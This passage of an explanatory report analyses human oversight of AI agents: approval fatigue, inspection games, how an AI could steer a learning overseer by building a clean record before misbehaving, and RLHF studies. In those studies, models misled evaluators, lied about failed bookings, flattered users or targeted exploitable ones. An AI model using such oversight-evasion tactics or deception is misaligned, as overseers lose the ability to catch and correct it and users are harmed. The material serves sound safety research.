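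Sharing reviewers also weakens each agent's reason to use them sparingly. Suppose n coding agents work on separate projects, with enough reviewers that b still equals the share of all proposals that the agents escalate. Each agent accounts for how its requests affect the answers it gets, but not how they affect the other agents. In equilibrium, each agent escalates a share 5n/(6(n + 1)) of its proposals. The average gain over acting alone is 25n/(6(n + 1)²), which is 1.04 for one agent, 0.67 for four, 0.34 for ten and 0.08 for fifty. So even agents that understand fatigue perfectly can lose almost all the gain from asking overseers, unless someone limits their requests or charges for them.

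If the number of agents grows but the number of reviewers doesn't, even perfect coordination can't stop the benefit per agent from falling. One reviewer can add about as much total value for ten agents as for one, so each agent gets about a tenth of the benefit. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that saturates before humans can intervene among the failures of multi-agent systems.

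The usual proposal is to ask the overseer less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have called approval fatigue a core weakness, and that Microsoft wants only high-impact or uncertain actions to reach people. How much this helps depends on how well the system can identify those actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

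*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that false alarms can take up most of the reviewers' time when harmful actions are rare. For example, the fast first stage of Anthropic's automated check flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of real overreaching ones. The full check, which reconsiders whatever the first stage flags, stops only 0.4% of harmless actions but misses 17% of the overreaching ones.

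Suppose the company's 100 agents take 6,000 actions an hour, six of them harmful, and the company sends every flagged action to a person. The first stage alone would send reviewers about 510 harmless actions and 5.6 harmful ones an hour, while the full check would send 24 harmless and 5 harmful. Using the first stage alone would stop more harmful actions only if the extra false alarms lowered the reviewers' catch rate by less than about a ninth. Anyone who wanted a harmful action approved could also deliberately add to the reviewers' load.

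*READY or Not* (2026) points out that the success rate of human review may depend on the escalation policy, because a more selective policy may send people harder cases. A reviewer's record on routine requests could then overstate how well she will do on difficult ones. But vigilance research suggests an effect in the other direction. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which observers detected a larger share of the targets when targets were more common, although they also raised more false alarms. So a reviewer who sees fewer harmless requests may be more likely to refuse the harmful ones.

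## When overseers learn from experience

An overseer who never tires may still check less over time, because the AI's record gives her reason to. Suppose a check costs her 1 and catching a harmful action saves her 10, so checking pays if she thinks that more than 10% of the AI's actions are harmful. She starts with a guess that carries as much weight as having seen one harmful action and four harmless ones. Her estimate of the harmful share is then

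(1 + harmful actions seen) / (5 + all actions seen),

which starts at 20%. After six harmless actions in a row it is 1/11, or about 9%, and she stops checking. Each harmful action she sees adds ten to the number of actions she needs to see before she stops.

This is reasonable, and it saves effort if the AI is as good as its record. But six actions is a small sample, and an AI that does harm 20% of the time will still begin with six harmless actions about 26% of the time. If its failures show up without a check, as when a faulty program crashes, her estimate rises and she starts checking again. If only a check would reveal the harm, she gets no more evidence and never learns that she stopped too early. An overseer who thought ahead would check for longer, because each check also helps her decide whether later checks are worthwhile.

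### An inspection game

The AI's rate of harm may also depend on how often she checks. Game theorists study this with the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to comply while the other decides whether to check. A coding agent that earns reward for finished tasks might, for example, skip the tests. Suppose the AI gains 2 from misconduct that she misses and loses 8 from misconduct that she catches. Unlike the AIs in the earlier models, this one can gain from something that harms the overseer, although it has no aim of changing how she behaves. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

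| | Overseer doesn't check | Overseer checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI complies | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| AI misbehaves | +2, −10 | −8, −1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the AI always complies, she does better not to check, and if she never checks, the AI does better to misbehave. At a Nash equilibrium, each player must therefore randomise at a rate that leaves the other indifferent. If she checks with probability y, the AI's expected gain from misconduct is 2(1 − y) − 8y = 2 − 10y, which is zero at y = 0.2. If the AI misbehaves with probability x, her expected gain from checking is 10x − 1, which is zero at x = 0.1. So at the only equilibrium, she checks 20% of tasks, the AI misbehaves in 10%, and she misses misconduct in 8%.

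In equilibrium, each player's rate depends on the other's payoffs, so a larger penalty for the AI doesn't make it misbehave less. If the AI's loss from being caught doubles to 16, the overseer's checking rate falls to about 11%, the AI still misbehaves in 10% of tasks, and slightly more of its misconduct goes undetected. Halving the cost of a check cuts misconduct to 5% of tasks.

### Why two learners can go round in circles

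Players who learn from experience may never settle at this equilibrium. Suppose each player repeatedly adjusts its probability in the direction that raises its payoff, as the learners in the potential games did. While misconduct is above 10%, the overseer keeps increasing her checks. Once she checks more than 20% of tasks, the AI starts to misbehave less. Misconduct then falls below 10%, so she checks less, and once she checks fewer than 20% of tasks, the AI misbehaves more again.

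If both players adjust in equal and very small steps, their probabilities trace an exact circle around the equilibrium. Starting from 15% misconduct and 20% checking, misconduct cycles between 5% and 15%, and checking between 15% and 25%. The overseer cuts her checks fastest when misconduct is at its lowest and about to rise.

Larger steps overshoot the circle, so the players spiral outwards. If each step changes a player's probability by a hundredth of what the change is worth to that player, misconduct reaches zero after a little over two laps. The players then keep circling in a larger loop, in which misconduct ranges from 0 to about 22% and checking from about 9% to 33%.

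A potential game excludes such cycles. Start with an AI that complies and an overseer who doesn't check, and let them take turns to switch:

1. The AI starts to misbehave and gains 2.
2. The overseer starts to check and gains 9.
3. The AI goes back to complying and gains 8.
4. The overseer stops checking and gains 1.

They are now back where they started. In a potential game, each switch would raise the shared function Φ by exactly the amount the switching player gained, so Φ would have risen by 20 while returning to its original value, which is impossible. A single function, F = 2x + y − 10xy, describes both players' incentives here, but the AI gains by raising it and the overseer gains by lowering it.

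So the cycle comes from learning combined with opposed interests, not from the overseer's learning alone. In the gridworld, where both players had the same payoffs, both could learn and still settle into stable behaviour. Even a slight conflict of interest is enough, since the cycle remains however small the AI's gain from undetected misconduct is.

### Playing against a learner

The AI in the inspection game could do better if it knew that the overseer was learning too. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies how much a player can gain from such knowledge. A no-regret learner is one whose average payoff over a long game is almost as good as that of the best single action in hindsight. If two such learners play a zero-sum game, their average behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. The inspection game has the same incentives as a zero-sum game,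 because of F, so its players can average 10% misconduct and 20% checking while their rates circle those values without settling.

Deng and colleagues prove that the informed player can get almost its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. This value is what the player would get by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the other respond as well as possible. The player uses the strategy it would have committed to, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best. Any other reply then loses the learner a fixed amount, and a no-regret learner can make such mistakes in only a vanishing share of rounds.

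In the inspection game, an AI that knows this keeps its misconduct just below 10%, so the overseer learns that checks aren't worthwhile and almost stops making them. If the AI is the one that learns, the overseer can use the same result against it by checking slightly more than 20% of tasks, whatever she finds.

| Per 100 tasks | Checks | Misconduct | Missed misconduct | AI's total payoff | Overseer's total payoff |
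|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 20 | 10 | 8 | 0 | −100 |
| AI steers a learning overseer | almost 0 | almost 10 | almost 10 | about +20 | about −100 |
| Overseer steers a learning AI | just over 20 | almost 0 | almost 0 | about 0 | about −20 |

The overseer gains far more from commitment than the AI does, and in this game she does better by staying stationary than by learning. About one extra check per 100 tasks gets rid of almost all the misconduct. But to keep checking at that rate she has to ignore her own experience, since each check now lowers her payoff by 1 and finds nothing.

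An overseer who commits to a fixed checking rate needs to know the AI's payoffs. If undetected misconduct is worth 3 to the AI instead of 2, she has to check more than 27% of tasks to deter it. If she sticks to checking 21%, the AI misbehaves every time and she loses about 8 per task. A sensible commitment would therefore let her check more after a bad record, but not less after a good one.

Deng and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, a player can't get more than the Stackelberg value per round from a no-regret learner with only two actions. An overseer who can only check or not check has two actions, so the AI can't gain more than 0.2 per task by steering her. It can still choose when the harm happens. Suppose she eventually finds out about all misconduct and compares the results of always checking and never checking over her whole career. After 900 clean tasks, checking is 900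 behind. Each act of misconduct reduces that gap by 9, so the AI can misbehave 100 times in a row before she starts to check. Its average gain is 0.2 per task, the same as with steady misconduct at 10%, but 100 failures in a row could do much more damage than the model includes.

Steering can be more profitable if the learner has three actions. Deng and colleagues give this example, with the informed player's payoff first:

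| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, +1 | +2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, but the informed player can do better against a learner that favours whichever action has the highest total payoff so far, as many popular learning algorithms do. The informed player chooses Top for the first half of the game, and the learner settles on Left. The informed player then switches to Bottom. Middle is now the learner's best reply, but its total payoff is so low that it takes the whole second half to catch up. Left soon loses its small lead, so the learner moves to Right, and the informed player collects 2 per round until the end, for an average of 1 per round over the whole game.

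An overseer who can approve, skim or audit, and who judges each option by its lifetime record, could have the same weakness. Deng and colleagues analyse a remedy, a stricter kind of learning called no-swap-regret. For each option, such a learner considers whether another would have done better in only the rounds where she chose it. In the example, she would notice that Middle beats Right in the rounds where she plays Right. No player can do better than the Stackelberg value against this kind of learner in the long run.

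Finding the most profitable way to steer a learner can be computationally intractable, as *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) argues. This is limited comfort, because building up a good record before misbehaving takes no difficult computation. (Whether AI systems have a reason to change their overseers at all is a separate matter, and comes next.)

### When learning protects the overseer

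If the AI and the overseer want the same thing, her learning can make both of them better off. In Tong's model, the human privately knows what she values and the AI privately knows how good its proposal is. Tong's main example has the same payoffs as the one in which the chief executive let a faulty login change go live, but it is set in a warehouse. A robot arm proposes to grab an item from the top shelf at high speed. Its sensors detect a partly collapsed shelf bracket that the floor operator can't see.

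| What the operator sees afterwards | Faulty bracket | Sound shelf | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | 70% | 0% | −1,000 |
| Item falls | 20% | 0% | −700 |
| Normal pick, instability later | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | 0% | 15% | +200 |
| Pick 30% faster | 0% | 80% | +500 |

The grasp is worth −840 on average if the bracket is faulty and +430 if the shelf is sound, so the operator wants to step in only if she puts the chance of a fault above 430/1,270, or about 34%. Like the chief executive, she puts it at 30% and would approve the grasp, so the robot doesn't ask and the stack probably comes down.

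An agreement that the robot asks only about faults would help here too. The robot's threshold for asking would then stay at about a 12% chance that she would want to stop, however rare faults are. Without the agreement, every faulty grasp goes ahead as long as she thinks faults are uncommon, so a good reputation makes the robot's rare hazards more likely to get through.

The operator can get out of this situation by watching what happens, which Tong calls passive learning. In the warehouse, one grasp is enough. If something falls, she knows the shelf was faulty. If she sees a normal pick followed by instability, which is twice as likely with a faulty bracket, her estimate of the probability of a fault rises from 30% to 46%. In both cases she will oversee the next grasp, but she loses 840 on average by learning this way.

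Less obvious faults take longer to learn about. Tong measures the operator's belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a fault to the probability of no fault. Let L be the distance from the operator's starting belief to the 34% threshold, η the average evidence of a fault that one outcome provides when the proposal is faulty, and M the most evidence of a fault that any single outcome can provide. The expected number of grasps before the operator starts to oversee is then between L/η and (L + M)/η.

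For example, suppose a visible failure follows 10% of faulty grasps and 5% of sound ones, with the outcome values adjusted to keep the average payoffs the same. An operator who starts at 30% needs between 9 and 42 grasps on average. One who starts at 5%, perhaps after years of good service, needs between 110 and 144, with an average loss of 840 each time. The calculation also assumes, as Tong's model does, that the proposal's quality never changes. If a different shelf were damaged each week, she would learn less about the next grasp from past failures.

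A credible request works much faster. In Tong's repeated game, the operator decides whether to oversee before she sees the robot's request, so the first request comes too late to stop the grasp, but she oversees from the next round on. If the robot gives each later round 95% of the weight of the one before, and estimates more than about a 12.5% chance that she would want to stop, asking about every faulty grasp is better than never asking. Tong doesn't compare this policy with passive learning, and the best way to combine them is an open problem.

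Requests are credible only if the robot is selective. If it asked about every grasp, the operator would learn nothing from a request, her estimate would stay at 30%, and she would approve. So too many requests could make her less useful even if they never tired her. The method also depends on shared interests. The warehouse robot benefits if she knows about the fault, whereas the AI in the inspection game would have no reason to report its own misconduct.

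### How users' habits change over months

Real users do give an AI more freedom as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used its coding agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

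Anthropic concludes that experienced users still exercise oversight, but approve fewer individual actions and instead monitor the work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data less favourably, saying that these users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

The interruptions may not make up for the lost approvals. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so some interruptions may only replace refusals. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People also often interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. In 32% of cases they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

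The trend towards automatic approval is also hard to interpret. The agent asks for approval by default, so some users may just be changing a setting they never liked. And the comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025. Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

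Some of the growing trust could be justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with people checking less because the agent's record has improved. However, Anthropic estimated that when its customers' agents used tools, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes may be harder to spot.

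The study does not count the harmful actions that users missed. In the inspection game, an overseer is right to check less only if the rate of misconduct is below 10%. The approval and interruption rates could look the same whether misconduct is above or below that threshold.

### Losing the skill to check

Experience can also make an overseer worse at checking if the AI does work that used to keep her in practice. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system can do by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are less prepared for the times when they most need to step in.

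The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

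After the AI was introduced, the examination date determined whether a doctor used it, so doctors couldn't save it for difficult patients. But the comparison between the two periods was not randomised. The later patients were somewhat younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences could still have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that the AI alone caused the drop. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews the wider evidence that reliance on AI harms doctors' performance and concludes that it doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

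It is also unclear how much the missed adenomas mattered. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination was practically unchanged, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. The doctors found cancer in 6 of 795 patients before and 8 of 648 after.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it, and after they no longer had it. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

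| Norwegian doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after the AI. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A modest loss is therefore possible, but one as large as the 31% fall in adjusted odds in Poland looks unlikely.

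The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would miss a decline limited to the smallest ones. The Polish situation is probably more relevant to oversight, because an overseer who works with an AI every day doesn't get a long break from it.

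Suppose the overseer's detection rate in the inspection game fell by about a fifth, as in the Polish case, so that she caught only 79% of the misconduct in the tasks she checked. At the new equilibrium, she would check about 25% of tasks instead of 20%, and the AI would misbehave in about 13% instead of 10%. Even though she checked more often, she would miss about 10 cases of misconduct in every 100 tasks, up from 8.

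## When the AI influences the overseer

An AI has an influence incentive if it can expect to gain from changing how its overseer judges or responds. This incentive can arise without anyone intending it. If the AI's actions can change the overseer's state and its reward depends on her verdict, then changing her state is one way to earn reward.

The AI in the off-switch game receives whatever the action is really worth to the human. Developers can rarely measure that, so they often reward a system for what people approve. Suppose the coding agent earns 1 for each approved proposal and nothing else. A perfect overseer approves 80 of every 100 proposals. The agent could raise that to 98 by writing better code, or by getting her to approve 90% of the harmful proposals:

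| | Approvals per 100 proposals | Harmful actions run | Value of asking, before the penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect overseer (b = 0) | 80 | 0 | 8 |
| Same proposals, b raised to 0.9 | 98 | 18 | 2.6 |
| Perfect overseer, 98% of proposals good | 98 | 0 | 9.8 |

Both changes earn the agent the same reward, so training will favour whichever is easier to find. An agent that received the overseer's own payoff would lose 5.4 per proposal if b rose to 0.9, and it would stop asking her because it would do better alone. The agent that earns approvals keeps asking, since it can't get an approval any other way, so monitoring how often it defers would not, on its own, reveal the problem.

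An agent can influence its overseer without a plan or any model of her mind. Suppose its summaries vary at random, and she approves slightly more often when a summary includes the words "all tests pass". Training on her approval will make those words more common, whether or not the tests passed.

### Rewards that depend on the judge's state

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such situations with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The dynamic version adds a set of "cognitive states", written θ, which include anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. It differs from the ordinary version in two respects:

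- The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probabilities of both the next state of the world, s′, and the person's next cognitive state, θ′. The AI's action a can therefore change the person as well as the world.
- Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can be good according to one and bad according to another.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state.

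| AI's action | Bob's natural judgement | Bob's judgement as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracies | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

Suppose the AI's reward at each step is Bob's judgement at that moment, as when a recommender system earns reward for each click. The first conspiracy theory earns −100, because Bob is still in his natural state, and each later one earns +100. Over two steps, showing conspiracies earns 0 in total and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so it pays to convert him. (A shorter planning horizon is one possible remedy, and comes later.)

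Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can change in only one way and can't change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change, however much reward it loses at first. Suppose the coding agent has to give up 50 approvals to get its overseer into the habit of skimming. If skimming raises b from 0 to 0.9, the agent gains 0.18 approvals per proposal and makes up the loss after 278 proposals.

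### Whose judgement should count

The obvious fix is to score the AI by what Bob wanted at the start. The totals over ten steps are:

| Whose judgement scores all ten steps | Always show conspiracies | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment, starting in his natural state | +800 | +100 |
| Bob in his natural state | −1,000 | +100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +1,000 | −1,000 |

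Judging the AI's actions by Bob's initial preferences protects him if developers record those preferences while he is in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the AI will try to keep him one. If he happened to stop believing the theories, the AI would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Recording his preferences again may not help, because he will just repeat the views the AI has preserved.

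The AI could also lock in an overseer's old standards. Suppose developers train the coding agent on decisions a reviewer made in her first month, when she cared about speed and knew little about security. As she learns more, she starts to refuse changes she used to approve. An agent that still scores its work by her first-month standards benefits from talking her out of her new caution.

Using initial judgement doesn't even guarantee that the AI will leave a person's preferences alone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet, although poetry wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to take up poetry. He hates being a poet, but the AI keeps him at it because he originally wanted it.

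In earlier sections, a modeller could deal with a changing overseer by including the hour or her workload in the state. Including θ also works for predicting what the AI will do, and the enlarged model correctly predicts that it will convert Bob. But the modeller still has to choose the reward function, and so decide whether to score each step by Bob's judgement before it, after it, or at some other time. The most natural choice is his judgement at the time of the step, but this rewards the AI for converting him.

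The mathematics can't settle the choice either. Carroll and colleagues describe a second example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge while she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would say that the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the numbers can give both answers.

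The problem is milder when the standard for judging an action doesn't depend on the overseer. The correct label for a medical image is the same however tired the expert is, so FALCON, the system that allowed for experts' fatigue, needed only a count of past cases. A change that deletes a customer's data is harmful whatever the overseer comes to think of it, so a value of 2.6 really is worse than 8. But if she is deciding how much risk to accept for a faster release, her priorities are part of what makes an action good or harmful. If the AI has changed those priorities, her approval is no longer enough to establish that the action was good.

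### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human ratings of answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to score well with the reward model. Carroll and colleagues point out that people rate an answer after reading it, so an answer that wins them over has already changed the judgement they use to rate it.

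In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models more misleading. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

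| Task | Source of the training reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more accurate. In the coding example, a rise in b as large as in the programming task would lower the value of asking by 1.1 per proposal.

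The errors had become harder to find. The reading model made up more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests people tend to write. The evaluators weren't getting lazier, since in the programming task they spent slightly longer on programs from the model after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. So b can rise even if the overseer's reaction to any given screen never changes, because the AI changes what she sees.

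*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) casts doubt on how the models came to behave this way. It examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage, so they couldn't identify the right answer. The language model received only a short extract from the start of the passage, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer. Training could therefore still teach it to sound right without teaching it to be right.

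In a test that gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and made some smaller changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model showed no sign of exploiting its reward. The test covered only the reward model based on general preferences and did not repeat the human evaluations. In the programming task, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on answer length may have encouraged dense code.

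The critique doesn't dispute that the evaluators approved more wrong answers, but it does undermine the conclusion that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Wen and colleagues themselves found that a model misled people far less often when they trained it on true correctness. Together, the results fit the coding example, in which an agent rewarded for approvals improves its work if it can and otherwise makes the work look better. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they add that this has already happened in commercial systems that learn from their users' ratings.

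### Training on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when users themselves supply the ratings. They repeatedly let a model talk with simulated users, collected a thumbs up or thumbs down, and retrained the model on the result. Other language models played the users. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training, and it behaved well at the start in most of the four settings:

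- In therapy-like chats, users wanted support for something harmful, such as drug use or violence. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed and users couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- In advice chats, users wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
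- In political chats, it learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the method explored new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. When just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while it treated almost everyone else properly. An average false approval rate would hide this, because if 2% of overseers have a rate of 0.9 and the rest have 0.1, the average is only about 0.12.

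Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the harmful models and the original one. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy chats, even when they made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking chats, though, it mostly replaced lies about bookings with subtler attempts to put users off, such as asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

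The researchers built the weakness into simulated users, so the experiments provide a lot of evidence about how training responds to exploitable ratings, but little about how many real people give them. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who will rate it, so it can't tailor its behaviour to their individual weaknesses. A coding agent that works with the same reviewer every day and keeps a record of what she approved would be much better able to do so.

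### Flattery and changed judgement

The best recent evidence from real people concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users too much, flatter them or validate whatever they did. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Newer models have since overtaken some of the 11, such as GPT-4o and the Llama 3 models, so current rates may differ.

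They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a sycophantic or a more critical reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with an AI.

| Effect of sycophantic replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined disputes | Real conflict, live chat |
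|---|---|---|
| How far participants felt they were in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. So the replies that distorted people's judgement also got better ratings, as an influence incentive requires. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human made no significant difference to the effect on their judgement. The effect was stronger among those who thought the adviser was objective.

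These participants were judging their own behaviour rather than an AI's actions, and the researchers measured their views after a single exchange. The researchers also compared sycophantic replies with critical ones rather than with no reply. Some of the difference could therefore be due to critical replies making people less sure of themselves, which would be an improvement in these disputes.

### When tired approvals become training data

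Mitchell and colleagues combine influence with fatigue in what they call a potential feedback loop:

1. An overseer who is tired or has lost track of the work approves quickly, and accepts explanations as long as they read smoothly.
2. Developers treat her approvals as evidence of success and train the system on them.
3. The system learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
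4. She has even less reason to look closely, so her approvals become less informative still.

The coding example illustrates how much information the approvals lose. If the overseer is perfect, 100 proposals give the developers 80 good examples to imitate and 20 harmful ones to avoid. If she is so tired that b is 0.9, they get 98 examples to imitate, 18 of them harmful, and 2 to avoid.

Mitchell and colleagues present an argument and report no new measurements. The evidence for each link comes from different people, tasks and systems:

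| Link | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests make approvals less reliable | Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session | A test that follows the same people through a session |
| Tired approvals enter training | Developers commonly train on human feedback | How many of these approvals come from tired overseers |
| Training on flawed approvals changes what the AI produces | Williams and colleagues, with simulated users; Wen and colleagues, with a disputed training set-up | A test with ordinary approvals of an agent's actions |
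| The AI's new style weakens human judgement | Cheng and colleagues, for personal conflicts | A test with people who oversee agents |
| The loop feeds itself | None | A study that follows one system and its overseers through several rounds of training |

Evidence for each link in the loop doesn't show that the effect grows with each round. Each round might weaken oversight less than the one before, or developers might filter out hasty approvals. Developers also increasingly use feedback from AI models in place of human ratings. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a reason not to count on people to correct the system, but it also means that fewer approvals from tired overseers end up in training.

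### Influence that helps

An AI that never changed its overseer's mind would be a poor assistant. The warehouse robot in Tong's model helps the operator because its request makes her more suspicious of the shelf. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved far fewer harmful requests when the screen explained what the action would do. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot.

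An AI rewarded for approvals may have no reason to give this kind of help. Suppose the coding agent's overseer approves every good proposal and half of the harmful ones. A frank explanation of the risks would lower her approval rate for harmful proposals, b, to 0.3 and her rate for good ones, g, to 0.95. The value of asking, before the penalty, would rise from 5 to 5.8, but her overall approval rate would fall from 90% to 82%, so the agent would get more reward by not explaining the risks.

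Explanations can also do unintended harm. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people rarely check explanations in detail, and that explanations can be wrong and can anchor the reader's judgement. Both honest and misleading explanations might leave the overseer feeling better informed, so she can't rely on that feeling to tell them apart.

### Tests for telling help from manipulation

Carroll and colleagues say that an AI influences a person when that person's cognitive states would have developed differently had the AI done nothing. The AI has an influence incentive if every policy that maximises its objective influences the person. A company could approximate the comparison with an inactive AI by having some reviewers judge the same proposals without the AI's explanations. It would learn whether the explanations change decisions, but not whether the change is good. A ban on all influence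 would be too strict, since doing nothing would then be the best policy in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples.

They therefore propose a test that allows some influence. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every cognitive state they could reach. Suppose the AI can teach a reviewer to spot malicious instructions hidden in files. The lesson passes if she would welcome it beforehand, be glad of it afterwards, and not object to it in any other state she could reach. Converting Bob fails the test because in his natural state he rates ten steps of conspiracies at −1,000 and ten steps of nothing at +100.

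This test is very cautious. Nudging Diana also fails it, because her numbers are the same as Bob's. Every reachable state has a veto, including the corrupted ones, so if an attacker could persuade the reviewer that security checks are a waste of time, that version of her could block the lesson on hidden instructions.

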